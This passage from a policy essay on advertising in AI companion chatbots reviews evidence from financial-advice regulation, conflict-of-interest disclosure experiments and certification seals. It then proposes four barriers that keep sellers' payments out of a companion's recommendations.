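Financial advice offers the best evidence on whether such duties work, because researchers can measure how good a recommended product was. In the United States, investment advisers have long owed their clients a duty of loyalty, while brokers traditionally only had to recommend suitable products and could earn commission on them.

Egan, Ge and Tang (2022) studied variable annuities, a type of retirement product, and found that insurers usually paid brokers more for selling worse ones. Sales were about five times as sensitive to the broker's financial interest as to the customer's. In 2016 the Department of Labor issued a rule that would have imposed a duty of loyalty on brokers who advised on retirement accounts. Sales of annuities with high expenses then fell by 52%. A federal appeals court struck the rule down in 2018, before all of it had taken effect,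 so part of the drop came from brokers and insurers preparing for requirements that were not yet in force.

Bhattacharya, Illanes and Padi (2019) compared states whose courts hold brokers to a duty of loyalty with states whose courts don't. Where the duty applied, customers bought annuities that returned about a quarter of a percentage point more a year, after adjusting for risk. That is a modest but worthwhile gain of about $250 a year on savings of $100,000.

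Britain went further and banned the payments. Since the end of 2012, advisers there have had to charge clients a fee for new investment advice instead of taking commission from the companies whose products they recommend. A 2014 review for the regulator found that advisers were selling fewer of the products that used to pay high commission. But many firms stopped serving people with small savings, who were unwilling or unable to pay the fee. In the regulator's surveys since then, fewer than one adult in ten has taken regulated advice in a given year.

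This is the strongest evidence for Ambrose's worry that poorer users would lose out. The comparison isn't exact, because a human adviser's time is expensive and one more conversation with a chatbot costs very little. An operator could also replace some of the lost income with separate advertisements, which British advisers couldn't realistically do.

Disclosing a conflict of interest made advice worse in a well-known experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005). People guessed the value of coins in a jar, with advice from others who had seen it up close. Some advisers earned more when the guess was too high. When they had to disclose this, they exaggerated more, perhaps because they felt they had given fair warning. The guessers discounted the advice, but not enough, and earned less than guessers who hadn't been told. Disclosure could have a similar effect on the people who write a language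 model's instructions, even though the model itself has no conscience to ease.

Bad advice can also continue after commissions end. Linnainmaa, Melzer and Previtero (2021) found that many Canadian advisers put their own money in the same expensive funds they sold to clients and made the same mistakes, such as chasing recent returns. They evidently believed their own advice. A chatbot whose training data is full of supplement marketing could likewise give bad advice without any payment influencing it, and none of the barriers against payment would correct that.

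### Certification and tools for users

Most users will never inspect a contract or run a test, but a certifier could examine an operator's deals and prompts, test the companion, and award a seal. Snyder argues that the separation between advice and payment should be verifiable, and a seal would let users see that someone had verified it.

Earlier certification seals give reason for caution. TRUSTe was paid by the websites whose privacy practices it certified. The economist Benjamin Edelman found that sites with its seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without one, probably because dubious sites had the most to gain from looking respectable. In 2014 the FTC found that TRUSTe had skipped more than 1,000 of the yearly checks it claimed to make. A certifier for companions would be more credible if a regulator assigned it, and if operators paid into a common fund so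 that none of them could move its fees to another certifier.

Users could also check a companion's recommendations with other software. The man could ask a second assistant, from a different company, whether the tea his companion recommended was any good and what else he might try. A program on his phone could do this automatically whenever the companion named a product. But the program would have to read his conversations, which he may not want a second company to do, so it would be best if it ran entirely on the phone.

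The second assistant needs to be loyal too, because a tool that earns commission on sales is a poor judge of whether someone else's recommendation is honest. Honey, a browser extension owned by PayPal, promised to find shoppers the best discount codes. In late 2024, online creators accused it of replacing their affiliate links with its own and of letting partner shops hide better codes, and several sued.

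### The smallest set of barriers

A companion would need four barriers to give its users the protection that the host-selling policy gives children.

1. **No seller's money in the advice.** The operator and developer accept no payment for training material, prompts or product rankings, and the model gets no information about who advertises. They also keep advertising results out of decisions about the model.
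2. **The character never sells.** It doesn't appear in advertisements beside the chat, mention them, or ask for money for itself. The operator can list the premium plan and its price on a settings page.
3. **The memory stays out of advertising.** Any advertisement appears in a labelled slot, and the operator chooses it without using what the user has told the companion.
4. **Someone else can check.** The operator keeps dated records of its deals, prompts and paid training material, and lets an outsider examine them.

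Television needed only the second of these measures because stations already separated commercials from programmes, the host couldn't hear the children, and a recording of the broadcast was usually enough to prove a breach. An assistant needs the other three because it differs from television in these respects.

The remaining designs are useful but not essential for keeping payment out of advice. Choosing an advertisement only after the answer is written mainly makes it easier to prove that payment didn't influence the answer. Keeping advertisements out of sensitive conversations protects people from sellers in general, which the television policy never tried to do. A duty of loyalty would cover far more than selling.

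ChatGPT comes fairly close to this standard if OpenAI keeps its promises. To meet it fully, OpenAI would have to stop using memories and past chats to choose advertisements, use less of the current chat for that purpose, and let an outsider inspect its records. The second barrier would be harder for a typical companion app, because the app would have to stop its characters from asking users to pay for more time with them.
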